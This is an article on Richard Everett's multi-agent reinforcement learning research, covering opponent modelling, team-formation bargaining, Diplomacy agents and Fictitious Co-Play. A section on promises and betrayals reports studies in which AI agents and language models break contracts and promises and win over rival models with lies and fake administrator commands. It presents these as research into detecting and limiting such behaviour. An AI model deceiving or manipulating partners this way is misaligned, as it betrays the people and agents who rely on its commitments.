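# Richard Everett's research on cooperative AI and the veil of ignorance

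## Richard Everett's path from Oxford to DeepMind

Richard Everett is a machine-learning researcher who studies how AI agents learn to interact with each other and with people. In 2017 and 2018, Everett worked with Stephen Roberts of the University of Oxford on agents whose opponents change their behaviour. Everett later joined the Game Theory and Multi-Agent team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. There Everett co-authored papers on experiments in which agents negotiate and form alliances, and on Fictitious Co-Play, a method for training agents to work with strangers. Another paper, from 2023, reports a study in which people chose principles for an AI assistant behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's own position in the group.

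The record of Everett's time at Oxford is short. Everett presented *Learning Against Non-Stationary Agents with Opponent Modeling & Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) at a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. A version with Roberts as co-author followed at a AAAI symposium at Stanford in March 2018. That year Everett also wrote a paper with Adam Cobb, Andrew Markham and Roberts on inferring which places attract or repel agents from the movements of several of them. The *Annual Review 2017/18* (2018) of AIMS CDT, an Oxford doctoral centre for autonomous systems, lists this last paper among the centre's output. By 2022 Everett was affiliated with DeepMind in London.

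### Learning among other learners

Most of this research uses reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to gain as much reward as it can. For example, a program might play a video game thousands of times and gradually favour the moves that raised its score. The program learns a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. A policy for driving could include "brake when the car ahead brakes".

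When several agents interact, how well one agent's policy works depends on the policies of the others. An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most against the others' given policies. In rock paper scissors, the best response to someone who always throws rock is to always throw paper. Researchers who lack suitable opponents often use self-play, in which an agent trains against, or together with, copies of itself, as the backgammon program TD-Gammon did in the 1990s. In backgammon one side's gain is the other's loss, but much of Everett's later work concerns mixed-motive settings, where the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

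Alignment, by contrast, concerns whose ends the agent serves. It means making an AI system act according to human values or chosen principles. For example, an aligned assistant told to help the neediest member of a group does so even when helping someone else would be easier.

The Oxford work started from the problem of non-stationarity, which arises whenever several agents learn at once. Each agent's surroundings keep changing because the other agents change their behaviour. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with repeated rock-paper-scissors. When one player comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors. The first player then notices and changes again, and this cycle may never end. Each player learns sensibly from its own experience, but that experience is out of date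 by the time the player acts on it.

The problem has a compact mathematical form, which DiGiovanni and Tewari, in *Thompson Sampling for Markov Games with Piecewise Stationary Opponent Policies* (2021), give for two players. Let T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the players take actions a₁ and a₂, and let π₂(a₂ | s) be the probability that the second player chooses a₂ in state s. What the first player experiences is an average over the second player's choices:

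P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s), summed over all a₂.

T contains the rules of the game and never changes, but P changes whenever π₂ does. Single-agent reinforcement-learning methods commonly assume that P is fixed, so an agent that relies on one of them cannot distinguish a new opponent strategy from a new set of rules.

### The Switching Agent Model

Everett's workshop abstract distinguishes gradual changes in other agents' behaviour, which happen as they learn, from sudden ones. Everett wrote that most earlier work on multi-agent learning with neural networks had dealt with only one of the two. The Switching Agent Model (SAM) aims to handle both by combining reinforcement learning with opponent modelling, which means building a model to predict what another agent will do. In this literature, "opponent" means any other agent, including a teammate.

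According to the survey *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), SAM first uses a Bayesian neural network to learn a model of its opponent from observed sequences of states and actions. Such a network has a probability distribution over its internal weights instead of a single value for each, so every prediction comes with a measure of uncertainty. This helps because a surprising move means little in a situation that was rare in the observed data, but a good deal in a familiar one.

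The agent then learns a best response to the modelled opponent. For this step, SAM uses Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, an algorithm for continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel to any angle.

While it plays, SAM also checks whether its model still fits. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes how SAM keeps a running error for the policy it currently attributes to the opponent and infers a switch when the error passes a threshold. The running error has to decay, because otherwise small mispredictions would add up until SAM inferred a switch that hadn't happened.

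According to the 2021 survey, SAM and related methods build up a library of opponent strategies over time, with a best response to each. When an agent meets an old strategy again, it can reuse the response it already has. Continued learning can presumably handle gradual changes, leaving the library and the alarm to deal with sudden ones.

Mridul and colleagues find that SAM does not define exactly how the running error decays or how the agent chooses its next response after a switch. The agent misses real switches if the error decays too fast and detects switches that never happened if it decays too slowly. Because of these gaps, they left SAM out of their experiments, so their results do not compare it with its successor.

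### How later work took up the problem

That successor, OPS-DeMo, is worth following in detail because it spells out the part that SAM left vague. It assumes an opponent who chooses among n possible actions with certain probabilities. The agent starts with a bank of policies that the opponent might be following and a trained response to each. When the opponent takes an action to which a policy gave probability p, that policy's error for the step is 1 − p. If the opponent really does follow the policy, the error averages

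e_f = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

For an opponent who follows some other, unknown policy, Mridul and colleagues treat every action as equally likely, which gives an average of e_nf = (n − 1)/n. At each step the algorithm adds the observed error to the running total and subtracts a decay that lies between the two averages:

d = α·e_f + (1 − α)·e_nf.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strict the detector is.

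Suppose a policy picks one of four moves with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Then e_f is 0.48, e_nf is 0.75, and with α at 0.9 the decay is 0.507. While the opponent follows the policy, the running error tends to fall by 0.027 a step, but the algorithm keeps it from going below zero. If the opponent stops following it, the error rises by about 0.243 a step until it reaches the threshold. The agent then adopts the policy in the bank with the lowest running error and halves that error to avoid switching again immediately.

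The climb in this example is nine times as steep as the fall, and in general the ratio is α/(1 − α). This explains why Mridul and colleagues found that stricter detectors caught switches sooner but took longer to clear a policy that had become the right one again. For a policy that spreads its choices evenly, e_f equals e_nf, so the drift disappears and the detector doesn't work. Mridul and colleagues leave such opponents to future work.

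They tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid where two predators must catch two randomly moving prey within 40 steps. One predator switched its target every 100 steps without announcing it, and the other had to adapt. With OPS-DeMo, the adapting predator earned an average of 90.0 points per episode, 49.6% more than the 60.1 earned by a predator trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a model of its partner. The OPS-DeMo scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 18.8 against 53.0, because the PPO predator usually did well but occasionally failed to make the joint catch.

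The set-up favoured the method, though, because the bank contained both of the partner's actual policies and the PPO predator saw only the current state, with no record of its partner's recent moves. A partner using a policy outside the bank would have been a harder and more realistic test.

DiGiovanni and Tewari studied switching opponents theoretically. They measured an agent's performance by its regret, the reward it loses compared with an oracle that knows each of the opponent's policies and when each begins. They proved that against an opponent who goes through ℓ policies in T steps, their algorithm's expected regret grows roughly as √(ℓT), close to the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can achieve. With a fixed number of policies, the average loss per step therefore shrinks as the game goes on.

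The proof assumes that the opponent keeps each policy long enough for the agent to learn it, and DiGiovanni and Tewari cite Everett and Roberts among earlier experimental papers with similar assumptions. They argue that an advanced opponent has little left to learn, so it has reason to switch policies only when it tries to "teach" the agent something that benefits the opponent and the agent resists. This is plausible when a seasoned player faces a novice, but much less so when both players are novices, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

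Other researchers dropped the assumption that an opponent's strategy stays fixed between sudden changes. In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) model how the opponent learns. They report that their method outperforms MADDPG, a strong baseline that lets agents share information during training, when their method also allows this sharing, and performs comparably when it does not. They describe their evidence as initial.

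A 2018 method by Jakob Foerster and colleagues, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), goes further by trying to influence what the other agent learns. The first agent's expected reward is V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters, or numbers, that define the two agents' policies. A conventional learner improves this value, while LOLA improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, which itself depends on θ₁. Papoudakis and colleagues note that LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where most methods end in mutual defection. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* points out that LOLA needs access to the opponent's parameters, which a rival is unlikely to share.

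Other researchers have also continued to explore uncertainty, as the work on SAM did. In *Uncertainty-Aware Opponent Modeling for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report gains against opponents that behave with varying degrees of randomness.

None of these methods alone makes an agent cooperative. In the predator experiment, an agent used a model of its partner to hunt jointly, but an agent could also use such a model to find a competitor's weaknesses, which the 2021 survey lists among the benefits of the approach. Everett's abstract likewise describes people as learning to "observe, act, and manipulate" for their own benefit. SAM addressed how an agent notices what others are doing, which cooperation requires, but not what goals the agent should then pursue.

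### DeepMind and cooperative AI

The research questions at DeepMind were broader. Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) summarised the Game Theory and Multi-Agent team's recent work in the journal *AI Communications* and arranged the field's open challenges in a taxonomy. The work ranges from approximating basic game-theoretic concepts to simulating social dilemmas and training three-dimensional humanoid figures in team tasks. They say a signature aim of the group is to use deep reinforcement learning to explore multi-agent systems in complex environments. Their keywords include mechanism design, which studies how to write the rules of an interaction so that self-interested participants produce a good result, whereas an agent like SAM takes the rules as given.

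That overview has 27 authors, including Everett. Apart from the first and last names, they are listed alphabetically, so Everett's place in the list doesn't show what Everett contributed. The other DeepMind papers also have many authors, and few records show how they divided the work. Everett's part is clearest in SAM, which has two authors at most. Everett does not appear to have published a solo essay or interview on the risks of AI, and it would be a mistake to read a team's position as Everett's personal view.

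Part of the team's work is in cooperative AI, which Allan Dafoe and others set out as a research field in 2020. Researchers in this field study how AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that leave them jointly better off. Aligning each system with its own user does not guarantee such outcomes. For example, two purchasing agents, each perfectly aligned with its owner, can still end up in a deadlock that neither owner wanted.

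By 2026 DeepMind researchers were applying the idea to far more capable systems. In *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) object to training agents as though the world were a fixed, external source of feedback. When developers release such a system, people and other systems react to it, and the world stops resembling its training data. They call this the "self-undermining property of unilateral optimization". The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors, but here the other player is society. They want tests in which the other parties adapt, and they want developers to treat institutions as part of the design and preserve human agency.

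The first half of their argument follows closely from what researchers already knew about non-stationarity. The step to "unlikely to be cooperative" is harder, because a system might adapt extremely well to everyone around it and use that skill to get its own way. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which several actors settle on one of the possible equilibria between them, and an agent can be good at prediction but bad at taking part in that process. Their case therefore depends on more than the failure to adapt. Everett is not a co-author.

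A week later, on 11 June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and with support from Google.org. The company expects millions of agents from different organisations to communicate, negotiate and trade soon, but most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time. The funders want realistic test environments such as virtual marketplaces, stress tests of the protocols agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments, and ways to monitor agents already in use. They also want research on how whole populations of agents behave and fail, and how to detect a dangerous change in a population. Applications closed on 8 August, with awards due in the autumn. SAM's alarm compared an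 agent's moves with a model of that agent, but for a population of agents from many developers, researchers would first have to establish what normal behaviour looks like.

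## Experiments in which artificial agents negotiate and form alliances

Agents that predict their partners well still have to agree on who works together and how to divide the rewards. In 2020 Everett co-authored two DeepMind papers on this problem. In one, agents bargain over places in a team and shares of its reward. In the other, agents play the board game Diplomacy without exchanging messages, although players need allies to win.

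### Bargaining for a place in a team

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) gave five agents a task that none could do alone. Each agent has a weight representing the resources it brings, and a team succeeds if its members' weights add up to at least a fixed quota. The first team to reach an agreement divides a reward among its members, and everyone else gets nothing. An agent that insists on a large share therefore risks being left out.

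The experiments used two sets of bargaining rules. Under Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the game ends. If anyone declines, there is a fixed probability that the game ends and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, another round begins with a new randomly chosen proposer.

The spatial version, Team Patches, takes place on a 15-by-15 grid with a few coloured patches. An agent joins a team by moving onto a patch, and it sets the share of the reward it demands. The game ends when the combined weight of the agents on one patch meets a quota and their demands total no more than the reward, or after 100 steps without a deal. In one example, the quota is 15 and the reward is 7. The agents with weights 7 and 8 stand on the red patch, demand 3 and 4, and reach a deal. The agents with weights 6 and 9 also meet the quota, but they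 demand 4 each, which exceeds the reward, and they receive nothing.

The agents learned independently over 500,000 games, and Bachrach and colleagues then tested them on combinations of weights not used in training. For Propose-Accept, the researchers also wrote bots by hand. One bot, which offers and expects shares in proportion to weight, earned an average of 0.178 of the reward in a group with four learning agents. A learning agent in the same position earned 0.203, about 14% more. A more sophisticated bot, which uses the Shapley value explained below, earned 0.185.

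These margins are modest, and the bots were beatable. When an offer exactly matched the share a bot had calculated as fair, the bot accepted it only half the time. The four learners in each bot's group had also trained with it, although according to another passage in the paper, learners met bots only after training. The Shapley bot's share rose slightly, to 0.188, when it faced learners that had trained with the weight-based bot instead. The 0.203 figure is also odd, since five agents who split one reward can't average more than 0.2 each. Bachrach and colleagues accept that a well-tuned bot might win, but they favor learning because nobody has to write a new bot whenever the bargaining rules change.

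### The Shapley value

Voting weight is a poor guide to bargaining power. If two parties hold 49 seats each in a 100-seat parliament and a third holds 2, any two can form a majority, so the small party is as useful a partner as either of the big ones.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, measures this kind of power. Imagine that the agents join a team one at a time in a random order. At some point a new arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. An agent's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is that arrival. For n agents,

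φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all n! orders,

where S is the set of agents who arrive before agent i, and v is 1 for a winning team and 0 for a losing one.

Take three players with weights 4, 3 and 2 and a quota of 5. Any pair wins and nobody wins alone, so the second arrival always completes the team. Each player comes second in two of the six orders, which gives each a value of 1/3. If the quota rises to 6, the players with weights 3 and 2 can no longer win together:

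| Order of arrival | Who completes the team |
|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 4, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 2 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4, 3 | 4 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

The shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The strongest player's share has doubled although nobody's weight has changed.

Game theorists often call this division fair because it is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, such as equal shares for players that add the same amount to every team. This is a narrow kind of fairness, though, because a player that adds nothing to any team gets nothing, however badly off it is.

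Bachrach and colleagues compared the agents' average earnings with their Shapley values on 20 boards, or combinations of weights. In both versions of the game, most earnings were close to the Shapley values, even though each agent was only trying to increase its own reward. The fit was worse on boards where power was very unequal, because strong agents out-earned weak ones by less than the Shapley values predict.

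The agents might have deviated because they couldn't work out how strong they were. To test this, Bachrach and colleagues trained a small neural network on examples labelled with Shapley values, and it learned to predict them well. They then included everyone's Shapley values in the bargaining agents' observations, and the same deviation appeared. This suggests that the deviation comes from the learning process, where non-stationarity makes a good bargaining policy harder to find.

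Everett and his colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium of a simplified Propose-Accept game with a fixed number of rounds. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. With weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, a quota of 1 and ten rounds, each heavy agent gets 31.5% of the reward and each light one 12.4%. Their Shapley values are 30% and 13.3%. Equilibrium play therefore divides the reward slightly less equally than the Shapley value does, whereas the learning agents divided it more equally. This is only one example, but it makes it harder to attribute the learning agents' more equal division to the bargaining rules.

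In the last experiment, Bachrach and colleagues moved the heaviest agent's starting point in Team Patches from right beside a patch to as many as ten squares away, while the others started close to one. When the heaviest agent started near the patch, it could bargain early and demand a large share. As the distance grew, its share dropped significantly because the weaker agents had time to make a deal without it. Its Shapley value stayed the same because it depends only on the weights and the quota.

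Others have since used the Shapley value to guide bargaining as well as to evaluate it. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) describes a procedure in which self-interested language-model agents estimate each other's contributions and negotiate payments based on those estimates.

### Diplomacy without words

Diplomacy is a harder test of alliances because its players can back out of a deal, unlike team members in these games. Seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and the winner is the first to own a majority of its 34 supply centres. All units are equally strong, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. If France and Germany both send an army to Burgundy, neither gets in. France can break the deadlock by having a second army support the first, but Italy can cut off that support by attacking the second army. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out.

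In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) studied a variant of Diplomacy that bars communication. Their agents could coordinate only through their moves, for example by supporting another player's attack. Anthony and colleagues left negotiation in words to future work.

Even when players cannot communicate, Diplomacy has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal joint actions per turn, whereas a chess player has fewer than 100 legal moves. An earlier agent, DipNet, learned to imitate moves from about 150,000 human games, but its developers could not improve it with reinforcement learning. Anthony and colleagues also started from imitation, but to improve on it they needed best responses, and no computer could come close to calculating an exact one.

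Their approximation, Sampled Best Response, relies on a value function, a neural network that estimates how well each player is likely to do from a given position. It works as follows:

1. Sample several combinations of moves that the other six players might make.
2. Sample a set of candidate actions for the player itself, each with orders for all its units.
3. Work out the position that results from each candidate against each combination, and average the estimated values.
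4. Play the candidate with the highest average.

With B sampled combinations b₁ to b_B, the score of a candidate c in position s is

Q(c) = (1/B) Σ v(T(s, c, bₖ)),

where T gives the next position and v its estimated value to the player. Here is an invented example for France:

| Candidate | Opponents' moves 1 | Opponents' moves 2 | Opponents' moves 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Burgundy alone | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
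| Attack with support | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.21 | **0.20** |
| Hold every unit | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The lone attack is the best choice if Germany stays away, as in the first column, but the supported attack is best on average. The method tests every candidate against the same sampled opponents, so none scores higher just because its opponents were easier. The method is limited because it looks only one turn ahead and can't find a good move that isn't among the candidates.

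### Learning from past opponents

Anthony and colleagues built three training methods on this procedure. In the simplest, iterated best response (IBR), the agents play games using Sampled Best Response against the latest policy. A network learns to imitate the resulting moves and becomes the next policy the agents respond to. IBR can cycle endlessly through policies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Fictitious play, an idea from the 1950s, addresses this by having each player respond to the average of everything its opponents have done so far. A player who has seen equal amounts of rock, paper and scissors has no reason to lurch towards any of them. The two variants in the paper, both forms of Fictitious Play Policy Iteration (FPPI), differ in where they do the averaging:

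- **FPPI-1** trains its network to imitate the average of all the best responses so far. This means that it keeps imitating old and possibly weak play.
- **FPPI-2** trains its network to imitate only the newest best response. To create opponents, it picks a saved earlier network at random and lets it play for all of them. Everett's later work on Fictitious Co-Play also uses saved earlier versions as training partners.

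The main test put one agent in a game with six copies of another. The winner scored one point, or the survivors shared the point if the game ran out of time, so an agent exactly as good as its opponents should average one-seventh of a point, or about 14.3%.

| One agent | Against six DipNet | Against six FPPI-1 | Against six IBR | Against six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
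| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

All three methods clearly beat DipNet. A single FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% against six copies of DipNet, while a single DipNet agent scored 0.8% against six FPPI-2 agents. The ranking of the methods depended on the opponents, with FPPI-1 doing best against DipNet and FPPI-2 doing best against the newly trained agents.

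The feared cycling did not appear even with iterated best response (IBR), and later versions generally beat earlier ones. Anthony and colleagues partly explained this with results from Colonel Blotto, a much smaller game in which players divide coins among several fields. Exact IBR made no progress in Blotto because it always settled on a single predictable action, and any such action has a counter. Sampling added randomness, which made the method far more effective.

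The paper's contribution note lists Everett among eight people who designed and implemented the evaluation methods, which measured more than win rates. In games among themselves, the trained agents supported other players' attacks much more often than the imitation agents did, but helped defend others' positions less often. Neighbours were also at peace less of the time. More joint action came with less peace, as one might expect when the point of an alliance is to attack someone else.

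The evaluation also tested the agents against exploiters, which are agents built to beat one particular policy. The strongest exploiters won 48% of their games against six copies of their target. Training hardly changed this figure, though it did help against exploiters with less information about the target. Agents can thus become much stronger against the opponents they train with and still be easy to exploit for an opponent that studies them.

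Anthony and colleagues also considered future agents that can talk. They warned that the work "may facilitate the development of manipulative agents" that build trust and then abuse it. They proposed using games like Diplomacy as a sandbox where researchers can learn to detect and limit such behaviour before it matters outside games.

### Promises and betrayals

A DeepMind team that did not include Everett took up that proposal in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). The team started from the 2020 agents and let them agree on formal contracts about their next moves. When contracts were binding and specified every move, agents that negotiated won up to 2.49 times as often as those that did not.

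Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The more calculating of these deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators. To counter them, the researchers designed agents that punish broken contracts. Once a partner breaks a contract, a punishing agent stops maximising its own estimated chance of winning, Vᵢ, and instead maximises Vᵢ − Vⱼ, where Vⱼ is the offender's estimated chance. When most of the players punished in this way, the deviators won less often than the agents whose contracts they had broken.

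A deviator that had been tuned against six punishing agents kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. It typically waited to break one until turn 82 or later, depending on the type of contract, when it had much to gain and the others could do little about it. It still won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than they did. The threat of retaliation kept it honest only until then, and agents that kept learning might stop punishing altogether, because punishing also hurts the punisher. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that repeated games or reputation systems might help.

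In the same year, Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in the full game of Diplomacy, which includes negotiation in ordinary language. Cicero combined a language model with planning algorithms. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that attributes its success mainly to better strategy rather than to skill in negotiation.

Cicero needed special training on human games, but Duffy and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without it. They also tracked the promises of four models, which broke between 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51% (Kimi K2) of them. The models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but broke 60% to 78% of their promises to support someone or join an attack.

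Those figures look much worse than the tuned deviator's 99.7%, but they measure something different. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the models they benchmarked often gave illegal orders, so some of the betrayals may have been confusion. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues designed a test that can tell the difference. It records what a model privately intends, what it announces and what it then does, which separates a planned lie from a later change of mind.

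Lying also worked on other models. Duffy and colleagues had one model try to win over hostile players, all run by Mistral Small. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and commands from a fake administrator succeeded 31% of the time. Newer and larger models may be harder to fool. *Four Bridges* (2026) continues the sandbox approach with a game in which one agent has private information and no agent is told to deceive, so any deception is the model's own initiative.

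Other researchers have studied commercial negotiation rather than board games. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models' supply-chain bargaining to that of a theoretically rational negotiator. More capable models captured more of the available gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. Yale researchers ran 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

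### From artificial partners to people

Most of this work tests artificial agents only against one another, which is an advantage for some purposes. Kramár and colleagues could run 10,000 games for each mixture of honest and dishonest agents, and Bachrach and colleagues could move one agent a few squares while keeping everything else the same. Nobody could run such experiments with people. If breaking promises benefits fairly simple agents under some set of rules, anyone planning to use those rules with more capable agents should expect the same incentive.

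In the fixed-length version of Propose-Accept, a rational agent in the last round accepts 1 unit out of 20, because it would otherwise get nothing. But people in bargaining experiments often reject such offers because they find them insulting. An agent that has bargained only with reward maximisers has had no reason to learn that people do this.

The Diplomacy results show a hint of the problem. Anthony and colleagues tried many variants of their training, which differed in the source of candidate moves. Variants that used only the latest policy averaged 14.4% against a mixed group of trained agents and 13.7% against DipNet, the most human-like opponent in the study. Variants that used the original imitation of human play averaged 9.3% against the mixed group and 25.5% against DipNet. Anthony and colleagues suggest that staying close to the human style helped agents play among others with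 that style.

Although language models learn from human writing, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found that they negotiate with a different mix of tactics than people do. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, they gave models situations from human games and compared the use of tactics such as reassurance, compliments and talk about specific moves. Further training on human games brought the models closer to people. But an agent that sounds like a person can still misjudge what a person will accept, so agents also need to be tested in games with people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cooperate to Compete*, using a game of conquest in which players make private, non-binding deals. They ran some games among AI agents alone and others with human players against AI opponents.

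## Tests with unfamiliar partners, artificial and human

Agents that train together adapt to each other's behavior. Several of Everett's DeepMind papers examine social generalization, which is how well agents perform with partners they did not train with. These partners include other programs and 114 people who played a cooking game.

### Why self-play agents fail with strangers

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor. They pass smoothly if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and otherwise they collide. An agent trained by self-play settles on one side more or less by chance. It always passes copies of itself smoothly, so it has no reason to watch what the other agent does. When it meets an agent that settled on the other side, they collide every time.

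Let J(π, σ) be the average reward a pair earns when one agent follows policy π and the other follows σ. Self-play maximises J(π, π), but a test with an unfamiliar partner measures J(π, σ) for a σ absent from training. If two agents approaching each other earn 1 for passing and 0 for colliding, the policy "always keep left" scores 1 in self-play and 0 with a partner who always keeps right.

An expert agent that has only worked with other experts has similar trouble, because it has never had to deal with a less skilled partner, such as one who stands still in a doorway. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) describe self-play agents as brittle and stubborn collaborators. They add that training a population of agents together doesn't reliably help when all the agents share the same reward, because the agents come to play the same way.

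### When varied training helps

Everett and Kevin McKee contributed equally to *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021), which measured how much variety helps in four simple games. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and in Capture the Flag, teams of two compete. In Traffic Navigation, eight players try to reach their destinations without colliding. In HarvestPatch, six players gather apples that regrow only if some are left nearby.

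The researchers needed a measure of variety that worked in every game. Their expected action variation is roughly the chance that two agents drawn from a population would act differently in the same situation. It averages the distance between the agents' action probabilities,

½ Σ |π₁(a | s) − π₂(a | s)|, summed over all actions a.

If one agent turns left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, and both otherwise turn right, the distance is 0.7.

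Larger populations showed more varied behavior in all four games, but this improved performance in only two. In Capture the Flag, the agents' rating on the Elo scale used in chess rose from 751 for a single self-play agent to 936 for a population of two and 1,145 for a population of sixteen. In Overcooked, the largest gain also came between one agent and two. In HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation, agents from populations of eight did no better than self-play agents. McKee and colleagues note that different actions can lead to the same result, so a population can score high on their measure of variety without containing many different strategies.

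Training on varied maps helped more consistently. After training on about 1,000 maps, agents did almost as well on new maps as on familiar ones. But training on more maps sometimes lowered performance on familiar ones. On a map that all the Capture the Flag agents had trained on, those trained on 100 maps had a rating of 1,245, compared with 1,124 for those trained on 10,000.

### Fictitious Co-Play

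Fictitious Co-Play provides variety in both conventions and skill. Everett and DJ Strouse share the credit for equal contributions to the paper. The method works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that they settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each: the untrained agent, one that earns about half the final reward, and the fully trained agent.
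3. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The new agent therefore learns an approximate best response to the whole pool, maximising

(1/96) Σ J(π, σₖ), summed over the 96 partners σₖ.

If half the partners in the corridor keep left and half keep right, "always keep left" scores only 0.5, while an agent that watches its partner and keeps to the same side can score close to 1. The new agent has to adapt because its frozen partners can't. In fictitious play, old opponents keep the learner from cycling through the same strategies, but here the old versions represent partners who are still learning.

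The test was a version of Overcooked. Two players put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both earn the same reward. There were five kitchens. In one, a counter separates the players, so one has to pass tomatoes and dishes to the other. In another, the players must walk round a ring in the same direction or block each other.

Strouse and colleagues compared the method with self-play, population play among 32 agents, and behavioural cloning play. The last of these, which Carroll and others had used in an earlier study, trains an agent to cooperate with a program that has learned to imitate people from recorded games.

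Fictitious Co-Play beat all three with every group of unfamiliar artificial partners, including an imitation of human play. The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table shows average deliveries per game:

| Training pool | With imitated human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three versions of each partner | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
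| Fully trained versions only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained versions only, with varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Including the weaker versions in training made the biggest difference. An agent trained with all three versions of only four partners made 8.4 deliveries with the imitated human, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 experts. Training with more than 32 partners brought little further gain.

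### The cooking game with people

For the main test, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents per dish on top of base pay. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to a little over three dishes per game.

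People delivered significantly more dishes with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the other agents. The t statistic, which divides a difference by its margin of uncertainty, was 12.3 against self-play, 8.2 against population play and 7.8 against behavioural cloning play. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 0.001 in each case. These results combine all five kitchens, and in some individual kitchens the agent only matched the others.

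The participants' preferences also favoured the new agent, but less decisively than their scores did. They clearly preferred it to the self-play agent (p < 0.001), but their preference for it over behavioural cloning play was only just significant by the usual standard (p = 0.047). In two kitchens, they sometimes preferred other partners. Although people scored about equally well with behavioural cloning play and population play, they preferred behavioural cloning play (p = 0.003).

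The Fictitious Co-Play agent's movements may explain why it did well. Like people, it used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving, probably because it got stuck less often. One participant complained that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

The phrase "without human data" in the paper's title applies only to the training. Strouse and colleagues settled on 32 partners after testing different numbers with the imitation of human play, which was built from recorded games. Their behavioural cloning model learned from 12,000 steps of human play per kitchen, compared with 18,000 in the earlier study, and might have been a stronger rival with more data.

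Strouse and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the kinds of partners by hand, that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners, and that the method needs a known, fixed reward. If people have aims that the reward leaves out, practising with more partners who pursue that reward won't reveal those aims.

### Melting Pot

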